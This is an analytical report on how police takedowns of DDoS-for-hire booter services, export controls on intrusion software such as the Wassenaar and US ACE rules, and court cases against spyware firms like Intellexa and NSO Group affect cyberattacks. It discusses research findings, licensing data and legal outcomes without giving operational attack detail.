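Collier and colleagues found five periods in which attacks fell significantly worldwide:

| Event | Date | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section | October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| British court sentences a teenager over the vDOS booter | December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, and arrest its alleged administrators | April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
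| American court sentences an author of Mirai, software used in record-breaking attacks | October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests | December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

The longest fall followed the closure of the HackForums section where booters advertised. The forum's owner closed it after an FBI agent phoned, and no new arrest was required. The booters could still operate, but they had lost their main place to advertise, and customers could no longer compare them there.

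Publicity about punishment had less predictable effects. Two of the five falls followed sentencing, but other widely reported sentences, including a two-year term for the operator of the booter Titaniumstresser, were not followed by a significant fall. The large drop after the Mirai sentence also coincided with other police activity. Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases have no consistent effect. They cite research suggesting that well-publicised sentences increased sales on online drug markets.

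Arresting customers might work better than arresting operators, but the data are not enough to tell. In December 2016, police in 13 countries arrested 34 people and interviewed and cautioned 101 suspects in an operation against booter users. The operation fell in the middle of the 13-week drop that followed the HackForums closure, so it may have prolonged the drop or had no effect.

Payment companies had some success against booters without identifying anyone to the police. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, the operators switched to bitcoin. But only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal did the same, according to Brunt and colleagues, as cited by Collier and colleagues. Some of the others may have moved to another booter. Still, vDOS lost most of those customers over a fairly small inconvenience, which suggests that restrictions may help even if determined people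 can get around them.

### Warning people who search for attacks

From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters. The adverts warned that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. They cost a few thousand pounds, and in January 2018 Google displayed them about 12,700 times.

Attacks on the UK had been rising throughout 2017, though more slowly than attacks on the United States. During the advertising campaign they stopped rising, while attacks on the United States rose faster than before. Attacks on the UK began rising again a few months after the campaign ended. Collier and colleagues think the campaign discouraged new customers rather than existing ones.

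This result is better evidence about attackers than the treaty study's, even though both studies count victims by country. Google showed the adverts only in the UK, so if they reduced attacks on British victims, they must have done so mainly by influencing people in Britain, whom the police could have arrested.

The adverts may not have been the only cause. A British teenager received the vDOS sentence in the month the campaign began. British police were also visiting suspected customers at home and inviting some to workshops. Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that these visits, alone or combined with the adverts, could explain the result.

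Their own study tested seven later advertising campaigns, which the Dutch police coordinated in the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. It compared attacks in those countries in 2021 and 2022 with attacks in similar European countries that ran no adverts. Five campaigns had no statistically significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% during the Portuguese campaign but rose by 30% during one of the Dutch campaigns. The Norwegian campaign ended early because Google suspended the police's account for breaking its advertising rules.

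The mixed results of seven campaigns are better evidence than one apparent success, but they don't show that warnings are useless. Attack numbers vary so much that the researchers could not distinguish a 27% fall in Denmark from chance, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Also, all the British adverts had threatened gamers with the law, while many of the later ones instead appealed to their consideration for their friends.

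Experiments with warnings on hacked computers have had mixed results too. Researchers set up vulnerable machines that displayed a legal warning to anyone who broke in. According to Moneva and Leukfeldt, the warnings did not reduce the number of break-ins or repeat visits, but in some experiments intruders left sooner. Many of the intruders may have been automated programs, which a warning can't deter, so a supplier's notice to verified customers might work better than these experiments suggest.

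Home visits are closer to what police could do if suppliers verified their customers. In 2015, after someone leaked the customer database of the booter LizardStresser, British police arrested six buyers and visited about 50 other registered users. They could do this only because they had a list of users. Nobody has isolated the effect of such visits, which is unfortunate because they combine identification with a quick and fairly mild response.

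### What happens in safe havens

The people arrested in these operations were in countries such as Britain, the United States, Israel, the Netherlands, Croatia, Canada and Serbia. The studies therefore provide little evidence about attackers whose governments protect them.

Collier and colleagues found that after police seized Webstresser, attacks fell significantly on victims in the United States, France, Germany and Poland, but not in Russia. They suggest that this is what one would expect given Russia's approach to extradition. But the fall in the UK wasn't significant either, although British police had arrested suspects there. And after the British court sentenced the vDOS teenager, attacks on Russian victims fell by 37%, the largest drop in any of the seven countries studied, which fear of extradition can hardly explain. Attacks on Russians may come from other countries, and the figures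 for a single country over a few weeks are noisy.

Russian hackers tend to avoid victims in the former Soviet Union, apparently because they are deterred by the only police force that can easily arrest them. This protects people in the region but does nothing for a hospital in Ireland, and may even direct attackers towards it.

An indictment that doesn't lead to an arrest is unlikely to deter other hackers much. Reports of sentences for people in custody had no consistent effect on booter attacks, so reports of charges against someone who remains free should deter hackers even less. An indictment can restrict where the accused travels, and it may help investigators in other ways, but none of these studies measures whether it reduces attacks.

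Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files or threaten to publish them unless the victim pays. Vu and colleagues mention that LockBit, one of the best-known gangs, resurfaced a week after police from several countries disrupted it in 2024. Booter attacks took longer to recover, but the comparison is loose because LockBit's return is evidence only that the gang survived, not that it was attacking as many victims as before. Booter attack counts also can't be used to estimate how ransomware recovers, because a ransomware gang can make far more money from one victim and so has more reason to rebuild.

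As with the Cobalt Strike takedowns, police can disrupt booters without arresting the people who run them. The booter seizures relied on American companies that register domains and host websites. Google also removed booters from its search results at the request of British police. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can similarly close an account without finding the person behind it.

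Operators can respond by choosing suppliers in other countries. Of the domains seized in December 2022, 88% were registered in the United States, compared with 69% of those seized in May 2023. The second figure covers only 13 domains, so the drop may not indicate a trend, but it does show how attackers might avoid this kind of pressure. They can move a website to another country in an afternoon, though replacing an unusually capable tool could take much longer.

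### How often users are caught

Arrests of booter customers are rare even where police cooperate. Webstresser had more than 138,000 registered users, according to Kopp and colleagues. In 2019, Europol reported that 250 Webstresser users in the UK faced police visits or warnings. That is less than 0.2% of all users, and many of them would only receive a warning. This figure somewhat understates the risk, because police in several other countries also planned to pursue users, and some people registered without buying an attack. The chance of arrest would have to be many times higher to approach the levels in the previous section's worked example.

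Police believe that many customers are minors, whom they would rather steer away from crime than prosecute. Investigators also can't visit everybody on a list of 138,000 people. A supplier with a few thousand verified customers would give them a much shorter list. Police would still need evidence of misuse, but they could follow up a larger share of cases.

### Which offenders responded

Most of the people who responded to these operations seem to have been casual customers. Vu and colleagues recorded visits to the seized sites. Only about 2% of browsing sessions began through a public proxy, which hides the visitor's address, and none used Tor, a network designed for anonymity. About 37% of visits came from the United States, roughly 5% each from Germany and Britain, and 4% from Russia. Three quarters of the visitors' addresses appeared at only one of the seized sites. Many users were within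 the law's reach, took few precautions and may not have known where else to go.

Making a service harder to find, or telling such people that it is illegal, can deter them for a while. Collier and colleagues think the British adverts worked by undermining what booter customers had told one another, that attacks were harmless and practically legal. They doubt that the adverts worked by changing anyone's estimate of the risk of punishment. A professional who has signed an agreement not to misuse a hacking tool already knows the rules, so reminding them of the law may add little.

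Attitudes changed over the longer term. Most booter operators in a 2014 study were unconcerned about the police. After the 2022 seizures, Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest on HackForums and far fewer claims that booters were legal. These posts come from people who chose to discuss the subject in public, and the number of attacks recovered despite this change in attitudes.

Of the 48 booters that the FBI seized in December 2022, 23 did not return. One operator said the business was too risky to continue, and others advertised their source code for sale or looked for work as programmers. Those who stayed became faster at recovering. After the May seizures, the nine booters that had lost their domains twice typically had their sites running again within one hour of registering a new domain. Taking away a tool seems to remove the less committed offenders first, leaving a smaller group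 who are harder to discourage and better prepared for the next attempt to stop them.

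## Export controls on intrusion software

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends a tool abroad. They act earlier than the police did against booters, which were already selling to anyone who could pay when they were seized. A seller that breaks the rule can be punished because it has an office and a bank account in the licensing country, but the buyer may be a foreign intelligence service that no court can punish. Export controls can therefore keep tools from dangerous buyers only if sellers apply for licences and officials refuse some of the applications.

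### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Most national controls on spyware come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states founded in 1996. Its members keep two lists, one of weapons and one of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Any member can propose an addition, but all the others must accept it. The arrangement is voluntary. Each state writes the lists into its own law, licenses its own exporters and decides which buyers to refuse.

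Wassenaar members have little common guidance on which buyers to refuse. The Wassenaar guidelines recommend that states exporting conventional weapons consider whether the buyer might use them to violate human rights. Bromley and Maletta (2025) point out in *Export Controls and Spyware* that the guidelines make no such recommendation for dual-use goods, the category that includes spyware. Members tell one another when they refuse to license a dual-use export to a non-member, but another member can still approve the same sale.

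The United States, Britain, Japan, India, Turkey and almost all EU countries belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia is also a member, and since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, members have found it harder to agree on new entries to the control list. Israel, China and the Gulf monarchies are not members, though some of the Gulf monarchies are important buyers of intrusion software.

Bromley and Maletta, of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, identified 43 companies that make spyware. Eleven are in Israel, nine in Italy and five in India. They count 18 in six countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement: Israel, China, the United Arab Emirates, Cyprus, North Macedonia and Singapore. But all of these except China have written the arrangement's dual-use list into their own law, so only two of the 43 companies are in a country that hasn't adopted it.

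The count probably understates the gap because it treats a tiny company and a market leader alike, and because public information about Chinese and Russian firms is thin. *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) reports that Israel's controls on intrusion software are also less strict than the Wassenaar text. Even countries with the same control list can make opposite licensing decisions about the same customer.

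### What the 2013 text covers

After the Arab Spring of 2011, journalists and activists reported that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to governments that were crushing protests. Wassenaar members responded in 2013 by adding two kinds of tool to the dual-use list. The entry on systems that monitor traffic across a national or regional network caused little argument, but the entries on intrusion software caused a great deal.

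Software must meet both parts of the definition to count as intrusion software. It must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or alter how a program runs so that the device carries out instructions from outside. FinSpy qualifies because it hides on a computer and copies data from it. An ordinary backup program also copies files, but it is not designed to avoid detection. The definition excludes several tools that researchers use every day, including debuggers and reverse-engineering software, which help them work out how a program behaves.

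The members defined intrusion software but chose not to control it. The 2013 entries instead covered systems and software for its "generation, operation or delivery", or for communicating with it, and the "technology" for developing it. In export law, technology means technical know-how, such as designs and instructions.

A presentation by the Wassenaar Arrangement gives two reasons for this indirect approach. Each instance of intrusion software is different, which makes it hard to list, and any infected device could be "a potential export violation". For example, a dissident whose laptop was infected in London would have broken the law by flying to New York with it.

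A company selling a complete spyware package therefore needs a licence for the operator's console and the servers that send out the infection, but not for the program installed on the victim's phone. This works reasonably well for complete packages, because the phone program is of little use to a customer who can't control it.

Export controls on intrusion software work less well for exploit brokers, who may sell an exploit on its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) confirm that the American version of these controls does not cover exploits, even unpublished ones that are ready to run. A broker might still need a licence to export the know-how for developing an exploit, and separate rules on military goods may apply to exploits meant for offensive operations. Some other governments seem to interpret the controls more broadly. Bromley and Maletta found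 indications that they license the export of certain exploits and advanced testing tools.

### The dispute over security research

The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the controls in May 2015. According to the law firm Steptoe, the proposal would have ruled out most of the usual licence exceptions for many of these products. Previously, sellers could rely on an exception for encryption software.

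Almost 300 comments arrived. The Federal Register (2022), the US government's official journal, groups the objections into three: that the entries covered far more than the members had intended, that licensing would burden sales that improve security, and that the control on know-how could cripple legitimate research.

One objection was that the controls could hinder security research. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes an exploit to prove that it matters, then explains to the software's maker how the exploit works. If the maker is abroad, that explanation could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. The researcher might have to wait for a licence while the flaw remained unfixed, possibly with criminals already using it. Penetration testers had a related problem, since a program that imitates an attacker has to deliver and control intrusion software too.

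The US government dropped the proposal and went back to the other Wassenaar members, who published a revised text in December 2017. They made three main changes:

- "Command and control" replaced the vaguer references to operating intrusion software and communicating with it. The old wording could arguably have covered a defender's tool that exchanged messages with captured malware in order to study it.
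- The entry on know-how no longer applied to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
- The entry on software no longer applied to products that only provide basic updates.

The second change does the most for researchers, but it covers only information shared to fix a flaw or deal with an incident, and only when the recipient is responsible for doing or coordinating that work. An American researcher can explain an exploit to a phone maker in Shenzhen so that it can fix the phone, but could need a licence to send the same explanation to a friend there who has nothing to do with the fix.

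The researcher could publish the explanation for everyone without a license, because American export rules don't apply to published software and technology. Publication helps defenders, who can read it too. But the control doesn't keep a tool from anyone, including criminals in safe havens, once its author publishes it.

The 2017 changes did not expressly exempt penetration-testing tools or exploits. That left each government to decide how to treat them.

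### How the American rule sorts buyers

The United States finally adopted the controls in October 2021. They took effect in March 2022, and the Commerce Department revised them that May. They included a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies make most sales without applying for a licence.

ACE sorts buyers by country and by whether they are part of a government. American export law puts countries into groups. E:1 and E:2 are under broad embargoes. D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, such as China and Russia, and D:5 contains those under an American arms embargo. D:2, D:3 and D:4 concern nuclear, chemical or biological, and missile technology. For tools related to intrusion software, the text in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* produces roughly this result:

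| Buyer | In E:1 or E:2 | In D:1 or D:5 | Only in D:2, D:3 or D:4 | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government body, or anyone acting for one | Licence | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| Bank, insurer, medical institution or subsidiary of a US company | Licence | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Any other private buyer | Licence | Licence, unless for vulnerability disclosure or incident response | No licence | No licence |

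Suppose a company in Boston wants to sell an unpublished testing program to a customer in Tel Aviv. The program delivers and controls intrusion software. It contains no encryption, unlike many testing tools, which the United States usually licenses under older encryption rules.

Israel belongs to some of the D groups but not to D:1 or D:5. The Boston company needs no licence to sell to a bank or a private security firm there, but it does need one to sell to the defence ministry. It also needs one if the private firm is buying the program on the ministry's behalf, because under ACE the firm then counts as part of the government.

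A narrow exception covers governments in D-group countries that also belong to a friendlier group, A:6. Law360 (2022) listed these countries as Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. Israel's national incident response team could therefore receive the program to deal with an attack without needing a licence. The Israeli police would need a licence to receive the program, but not to receive traces of an attack on a bank, such as malware found on its computers, for a criminal investigation.

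Whoever the buyer is, the company can't use ACE if it knows or has reason to know that someone will use the program on a system without the owner's permission. For example, it can't use ACE to sell to the security firm if the firm asks how to get into a rival's network. The Commerce Department added the same condition to the encryption rules because a seller could otherwise have avoided it by adding encryption to the product.

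These categories only partly match the buyers the law can reach. Requiring a licence for sales to governments makes sense, because foreign governments are hard to punish. But banks get favourable treatment even when a state owns them, so a state-owned Chinese bank can receive the program without a licence while a state-owned Chinese airline cannot. American police would find it equally hard to arrest the staff of either. ACE seems to select buyers mainly by what officials think they are likely to do with the tool, and to use the threat of punishment to deter the seller.

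The rule also covers "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The Boston company could generally share its source code with a Chinese engineer in its own office without a licence, but not with an Iranian one. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was much cruder because it excluded every foreign national.

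Export rules also cover only goods, software and know-how, not services, and this limit may matter more as software moves online. Hacking for a foreign client needs no licence under these rules unless the hacker also exports something they control. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that running a testing program from a server in the United States is not an export, even if the client is abroad. Bromley and Maletta think some companies already offer spyware as an online service, which customers use without receiving a copy. Governments have yet to settle how their controls apply to such services.

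### The European Union's version

The EU added the 2013 entries to its own list relatively quickly. Many of the companies involved in the Arab Spring scandals were European. According to Korzak, the EU debate was more about how far export controls should go to protect human rights than about whether they should. An EU regulation sets the common rules, but each member state issues its own licences.

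A new version of that regulation took effect in September 2021. Its main addition is a "catch-all" for surveillance tools that aren't on the list. A company needs a licence to export such a tool if the authorities warn it that the buyer may use the tool for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. If the company's own checks reveal that danger, it has to tell the authorities, who decide whether it needs a licence. The catch-all could cover tools that companies sell but Wassenaar members can't agree to control.

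It seems to have done little so far. As of September 2025, Bromley and Maletta knew of no reports of a government giving such a warning or a company coming forward. Five member states had automatically required licences for some unlisted tools by October 2024. Members had not used a procedure that lets them all adopt a new control together.

The regulation also requires no licence for sales of any of the listed surveillance tools between EU countries. A European Parliament inquiry reported in 2023 that some EU governments had used spyware against political opponents. Export controls would not have stopped a European supplier from selling spyware to those governments.

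### What governments approved and refused

Few governments publish enough to show whom they license. Britain and Switzerland release figures that separate surveillance tools from other dual-use goods. The United States doesn't, and an August 2025 law that requires more reporting to Congress will make only overall statistics public.

The EU publishes combined figures, which Bromley and Maletta collected up to 2022 and the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) extends to 2024:

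| Year | Licences for intrusion software | Refusals for all surveillance tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7 | not available |
| 2016 | 25 | 17 |
| 2017 | 16 | 34 |
| 2018 | 13 | not available |
| 2019 | 8 | 81 |
| 2020 | 10 | 32 |
| 2021 | 11 | 35 |
| 2022 | 20 (applications) | 37 |
| 2023 | not available | 20 |
| 2024 | 18 (applications) | 13 |

The most informative year is 2017, because its refusals are broken down by product. Governments granted 16 licences for intrusion software and refused 13, a refusal rate of about 45%. This is good evidence that the controls were more than a formality, at least in that year. But the refused buyers could still have bought intrusion software from a supplier in Israel or another European country.

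Refusals have since become rare. For surveillance tools as a whole, member states issued 293 licences in 2024 and refused 13, or about 4% of decisions. Officials may have become more lenient, or companies may have stopped applying for licences they expected to be refused. The figures don't show which explanation is right, and they are incomplete, since only 14 member states supplied data on surveillance tools for 2022. Some of the intrusion software in these figures may be testing tools for ordinary security firms.

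The figures are even harder to interpret because the Commission reports product types and destination countries separately, so outsiders can't tell whether the 18 applications in 2024 were for Norway or Azerbaijan. According to Quartz (2026), the Commission's explanation is that so few companies export these tools that combined data might reveal commercial secrets. Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns* reports that France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain refused to release their own data.

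### Licensed sales to abusive governments

Some of the damaging sales had official approval. Human Rights Watch (2026) obtained data showing that EU countries had licensed exports of surveillance tools to authorities with well-documented records of abusing them. In 2022, Bulgaria exported intrusion software, equipment for intercepting communications, or both to Azerbaijan. Human Rights Watch (2026) later said that Bulgaria had licensed exports to likely abusers between 2018 and 2023. The products included intrusion software, according to The Star's *Europe exports spyware to human rights abusers, watchdog says* (2026).

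An export licence for an abusive government does not prove that the government used the tool for abuse, since even abusive governments investigate ordinary crimes. But the purpose of licensing is to judge the risk of abuse before the tool leaves the country, when a refusal can still prevent harm.

A single export licence can cover many sales. In 2015, Italy's economic development ministry gave a global licence to Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to police and intelligence agencies, which let it export to many countries without a separate decision on each sale. That July, a hacker published the company's internal files. They showed that its customers had included the governments of Sudan and Ethiopia, though some of the sales predated the controls. The ministry withdrew the global licence in 2016, after which the company had to apply separately for each sale outside Europe.

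The withdrawal shows that a licensing system can correct itself, since officials could take away the company's freedom to export without waiting for a conviction. But they acted only after the leak had embarrassed everyone involved. If the ministry had looked closely at each customer from the start, it would already have known some of what the stolen emails revealed.

Officials who want to refuse a licence also face legal obstacles. In many countries the exporter can challenge a refusal in court, where the government may have to show that the buyer was likely to use the tool for serious abuse. This is harder to show for spyware than for rifles, because spyware may only help police find the person they later torture. In April 2025 the EU changed its criteria for arms exports, which also guide decisions on surveillance tools for armies and police. Governments should now refuse a licence if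 there is a clear risk that the export would "facilitate" repression, even if the exported item would not be used directly to commit it. Switzerland had gone further in 2015, when it required officials to refuse exports of internet and phone surveillance tools if they had reason to believe the buyer would use them for repression.

### Sellers that moved or changed their products

A company that expects to be refused an export license can try to operate from another country. After the controls on intrusion software appeared, FinFisher, the German company behind FinSpy, reportedly moved its work on such software to offices in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Korzak notes that moving is easy and that some observers call it "jurisdictional arbitrage". A spyware company is easier to move than a factory because it consists mostly of programmers and code.

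But Bromley and Maletta report that other companies in the field stayed and tried to comply. One European maker of network surveillance systems saw advantages in being subject to the controls, such as more political and economic support from its government. A licence can also reassure customers and banks in a way that an office in an obscure jurisdiction may not.

When a company moves its office abroad, the law can still reach managers who stay in the old country, and a sale they arrange from there may still need a licence. A complete move is much harder because the staff have to go too.

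The controls apply only to products that meet certain technical thresholds, so companies might also avoid licensing by selling a slightly different product. Digital forensics tools, which extract data from seized phones and computers, are a possible example. At least 15 companies in the EU make them, yet the official figures for 2021 and 2022 include only two licences or applications. Bromley and Maletta suggest that some companies may be selling products that fall below the thresholds.

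Hackers for hire break into someone's email on a client's behalf and hand over the contents, so the hacking tools may never cross a border. In 2015, Germany extended its controls to technical support for surveillance tools already exported, which covers a small part of this trade.

### Prosecutions are rare and slow

The best-known criminal case also involves FinFisher. Activists had found FinSpy on a fake website aimed at opposition protesters in Turkey. In 2019 several German organisations, including Reporters Without Borders and the news site netzpolitik.org, filed a criminal complaint alleging that the company had exported FinSpy without a licence. Investigators searched its offices in 2020, and the company became insolvent in 2022.

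In May 2023, Munich prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with breaking export law by selling surveillance software to Turkey's intelligence service under a contract they dated to early 2015. In Hacking Team's case, Italian officials had approved too much, but FinFisher allegedly sold its software without a licence, giving German officials no chance to decide on the sale.

The pending trial of four people is a more credible threat to other spyware executives than any published guideline. But the earlier research on deterrence suggests that the chance of being caught matters at least as much as the possible sentence, and that chance seems to have been low in this case. Activists found the software and journalists helped bring the complaint, and the authorities might never have noticed without them.

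Exports of intrusion software are harder to control than exports of physical goods because a company can send software over an encrypted connection, where customs officers can't inspect it. Finding an illegal transfer may require digital forensics skills that licensing authorities in smaller countries lack. Even when officials find that a company broke the rules, they may impose only a modest fine.

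EU countries reported 270 breaches of their dual-use export rules in 2024 and imposed 144 penalties, up from 192 and 122 the year before. These figures cover all dual-use exports, from machine tools to nuclear equipment, for which there were more than 130,000 authorisations and notifications. The Commission gives no separate figure for spyware, so we can't calculate how likely an illegal spyware exporter is to be punished. Better enforcement would not stop licensed sales like those from Bulgaria.

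### Did the controls discourage research?

The 2015 comments on the American proposal were predictions, often from people who knew the work well. They don't show that the proposal harmed research, because the government never put it into force.

Countries that adopted the original text provide better evidence. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in Tokyo where researchers win money for hacking phones and the phone makers then learn about the flaws. The company was unsure how Japan's version of the controls applied to the exploits. This legal uncertainty, rather than any refusal or prosecution, caused a loss to defenders. However, the contest returned to Tokyo in 2016 with a new sponsor, before the exemptions existed, so the rules had not made it impossible.

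The number of licences in Europe also suggests that the more alarming predictions were wrong, or at least that researchers didn't act as if they were right. If everyday research had needed licences, European governments would probably have recorded far more than 7 to 25 a year for intrusion software. But some researchers may have ignored the rules or quietly abandoned work that would have needed a licence, and the figures wouldn't include them.

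The revised American rule attracted only 12 comments, and they were narrower. One company warned that it would have to check whether foreign researchers worked for a government before talking to them about flaws. The Commerce Department accepted that exporters would sometimes have to check, but refused to drop the requirement because governments could otherwise obtain the tools through contractors. Another commenter said the department had grossly underestimated compliance costs at $2,520 a year, but no commenter supplied data or a different figure.

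The controls still impose some burden. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of an American training a partner company's security staff in a D:1 country. If the course includes controlled tools and a few local officials attend, the trainer needs a licence. A large company can ask its lawyers about the attendees, but an independent researcher may decline to teach the course.

The case that the controls chilled research rests on a few incidents rather than any measurement. It is strongest for the years before 2017, when the rules were least clear. The exemptions dealt with the most serious problem by covering reports of flaws to the people who could fix them. But they came four years after the original entries, and the United States took almost four more years to adopt the revised text.

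That delay may not have let many American spyware exports through, since Bromley and Maletta found only one spyware maker in the United States. It probably mattered more to other countries. Korzak argues that the dispute held back international progress for several years, while arguments over cybersecurity research overshadowed the human rights concerns behind the controls.

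## Court cases and sanctions against spyware companies

Export controls are meant to prevent a bad sale. Once a government has the spyware, foreign courts can rarely punish it for misuse, so any threat of punishment has to be directed at the supplier.

Spyware companies generally answer that they sell only to governments, which choose whom to spy on.

### The Predator trial in Greece

Predator is phone spyware from Intellexa, a group of companies whose founder, Tal Dilian, once commanded an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Its operator can access a phone's microphone, camera, contacts and files.

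In March 2022 the journalist Thanasis Koukakis learned that someone had infected his phone with Predator spyware and that Greece's National Intelligence Service had also wiretapped him, according to Amnesty International's *Greece* (2026). Four months later Nikos Androulakis, the leader of the opposition party PASOK, learned that his phone had also been a target. The head of the intelligence service and a senior aide to the prime minister lost their jobs over the affair. The government denied any political involvement and has always denied buying or using Predator.

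Accounts differ slightly on the number of targets. *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, gives 87. The Record's *Intellexa founder, three others sentenced to 8 years in prison* cites Greek reports of more than 90 targets in 2020 and 2021. The targets included ministers, military officials, prosecutors, opposition politicians and intelligence officers. Some of their phones may not have been infected.

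On 26 February 2026, an Athens court convicted four people of unlawfully accessing information systems, violating the privacy of communications and interfering with personal data systems. The four were Dilian; his ex-wife and business partner Sara Hamou, a specialist in offshore companies; Felix Bitzios, a former deputy administrator of Intellexa; and Yiannis Lavranos, whose company Krikel allegedly bought the spyware.

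The court sentenced each of the four defendants to 126 years and eight months, but they can serve at most eight years. Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* explains that the cap applies because the charges were misdemeanours. The court also suspended the sentences until the appeal, so they remained free.

An executive at another spyware company who is considering a dubious customer should therefore worry about eight years in prison rather than 126. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, told ICIJ that no court had previously convicted a spyware executive and sentenced them to prison. Research on deterrence suggests that a first conviction should worry other executives more than a longer sentence would. Still, the court convicted only four people in an industry with dozens of companies, and it did so more than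 four years after the hacking.

### Who ordered the spying?

The court tried people who had supplied the Predator spyware but did not try those who chose its targets. Prosecutors at Greece's Supreme Court had cleared the intelligence service and state officials in July 2024. Human Rights Watch objects that they did so despite documented evidence of official involvement, including the findings of a European Parliament investigation.

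In March 2026, Dilian said that he would not be a scapegoat and that his technology went only to governments, which were responsible for how they used it (The Straits Times, *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages*, 2026). His claim is hard to reconcile with the Greek government's denial. If Krikel bought Predator for itself, Dilian did not sell only to governments, and if it bought Predator for the Greek state, the government's denial is false. Another possibility is that a foreign government was involved, which is partly why a prosecutor has asked for an espionage investigation into the four defendants and eight other people.

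Dilian was later more specific, stating in an Israeli court filing that he had sold Predator to the Greek authorities, according to Carassava's *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission* (2026). He maintains that the sale was lawful, according to Skai.gr's *ΠΑΣΟΚ και ΣΥΡΙΖΑ ζητούν παρέμβαση της Δικαιοσύνης για τους ισχυρισμούς Ντίλιαν* (2026). Dilian has an obvious interest in blaming the state, but victims could hardly have got such a statement from the intelligence service. He might never have made it if nobody had prosecuted him, because punishing a supplier gives it a reason to name its customer.

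So far this has not led to charges against any official. Zacharias Kesses, a lawyer for the victims, cited the filing when he asked the Supreme Court prosecutor to reopen the case in July 2026. In August the prosecutor, Evangelos Bakelas, found no grounds to reopen it, according to iefimerida's *Ο εισαγγελέας του Αρείου Πάγου δεν ανασύρει από το αρχείο τη δικογραφία* (2026). Μουστάκα (2026) reported in *Στο αρχείο και πάλι η υπόθεση των υποκλοπών* that he shelved the case again in November, after a complaint from a serving intelligence officer. In Dnews' *Ζαχαρίας Κεσσές «NB Daily»: «Μην κάνεις μήνυση και εδώ είμαστε»* (2026), Kesses also says there is evidence that an Intellexa vehicle was inside one of the intelligence service's most secret sites.

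The four defendants' appeal was due in December 2026, and Dnews' *Σε απεργία «ποντάρει» το Μαξίμου για τη δίκη των υποκλοπών* (2026) described it on 1 December as still to come. Eight people whose phones were infected are also suing Intellexa and 13 individuals, including Dilian, for €1 million each, and a court is due to hear that case in April 2027. If the defendants win both cases, the two officials who lost their jobs in 2022 may be the only people penalised in Greece.

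### How WhatsApp got NSO into an American court

The Ninth Circuit rejected NSO's claim that it shared its customers' immunity in 2021, but WhatsApp still had to show a connection between the Israeli company and California. It based that connection on how Pegasus had reached the phones of about 1,400 people in 2019.

*When Courts Reach The Merits, Spyware Loses* (Villegas Bravo, 2025) describes how NSO created WhatsApp accounts and used them to call its customers' targets. The calls sent malicious code through WhatsApp's servers in California to each phone, which could be infected without the owner doing anything. In December 2024 the court in California held that NSO had exceeded its authorised access to the servers, violating the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. It also held that NSO had broken WhatsApp's terms of service by misusing its accounts.

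WhatsApp could sue over what NSO had done to WhatsApp's servers without having to prove which government had ordered each attack. NSO had argued in other cases that it could not fairly defend itself in the United States. Villegas Bravo, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, thinks this argument is much weaker now that NSO's witnesses have testified at a California trial.

People whom NSO's customers spied on have had less success. The journalist Carlos Dada and his colleagues at El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, were attacked with Pegasus at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021. They sued NSO in California, arguing that the attacks had also relied on infrastructure there. A judge dismissed the case in 2024 as "entirely foreign", but an appeals court revived it. On 30 September 2026 a judge dismissed it again, for lack of jurisdiction (Smalley, 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware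 case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*). The Knight Institute, which represents the journalists, announced that they would appeal (*Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*).

The journalists wanted the court to make NSO delete their data and name the customer behind the attacks. WhatsApp's victory gave its users some protection but did not reveal who had attacked them. A court that can reach the supplier could in principle force it to name the customer, which would help victims more than awarding damages to a messaging company.

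### From $167 million to $4 million

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.25 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. In October Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million.

Judge Hamilton reduced the punitive damages because the jury had set them at about 376 times the ordinary damages of $444,719. CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports that she would go above nine to one only for "particularly egregious" behaviour. She thought courts had seen too few cases of unlawful smartphone surveillance to put NSO's conduct in that category, though she accepted that later courts might. A nine-to-one ratio puts the punitive damages at about $4 million.

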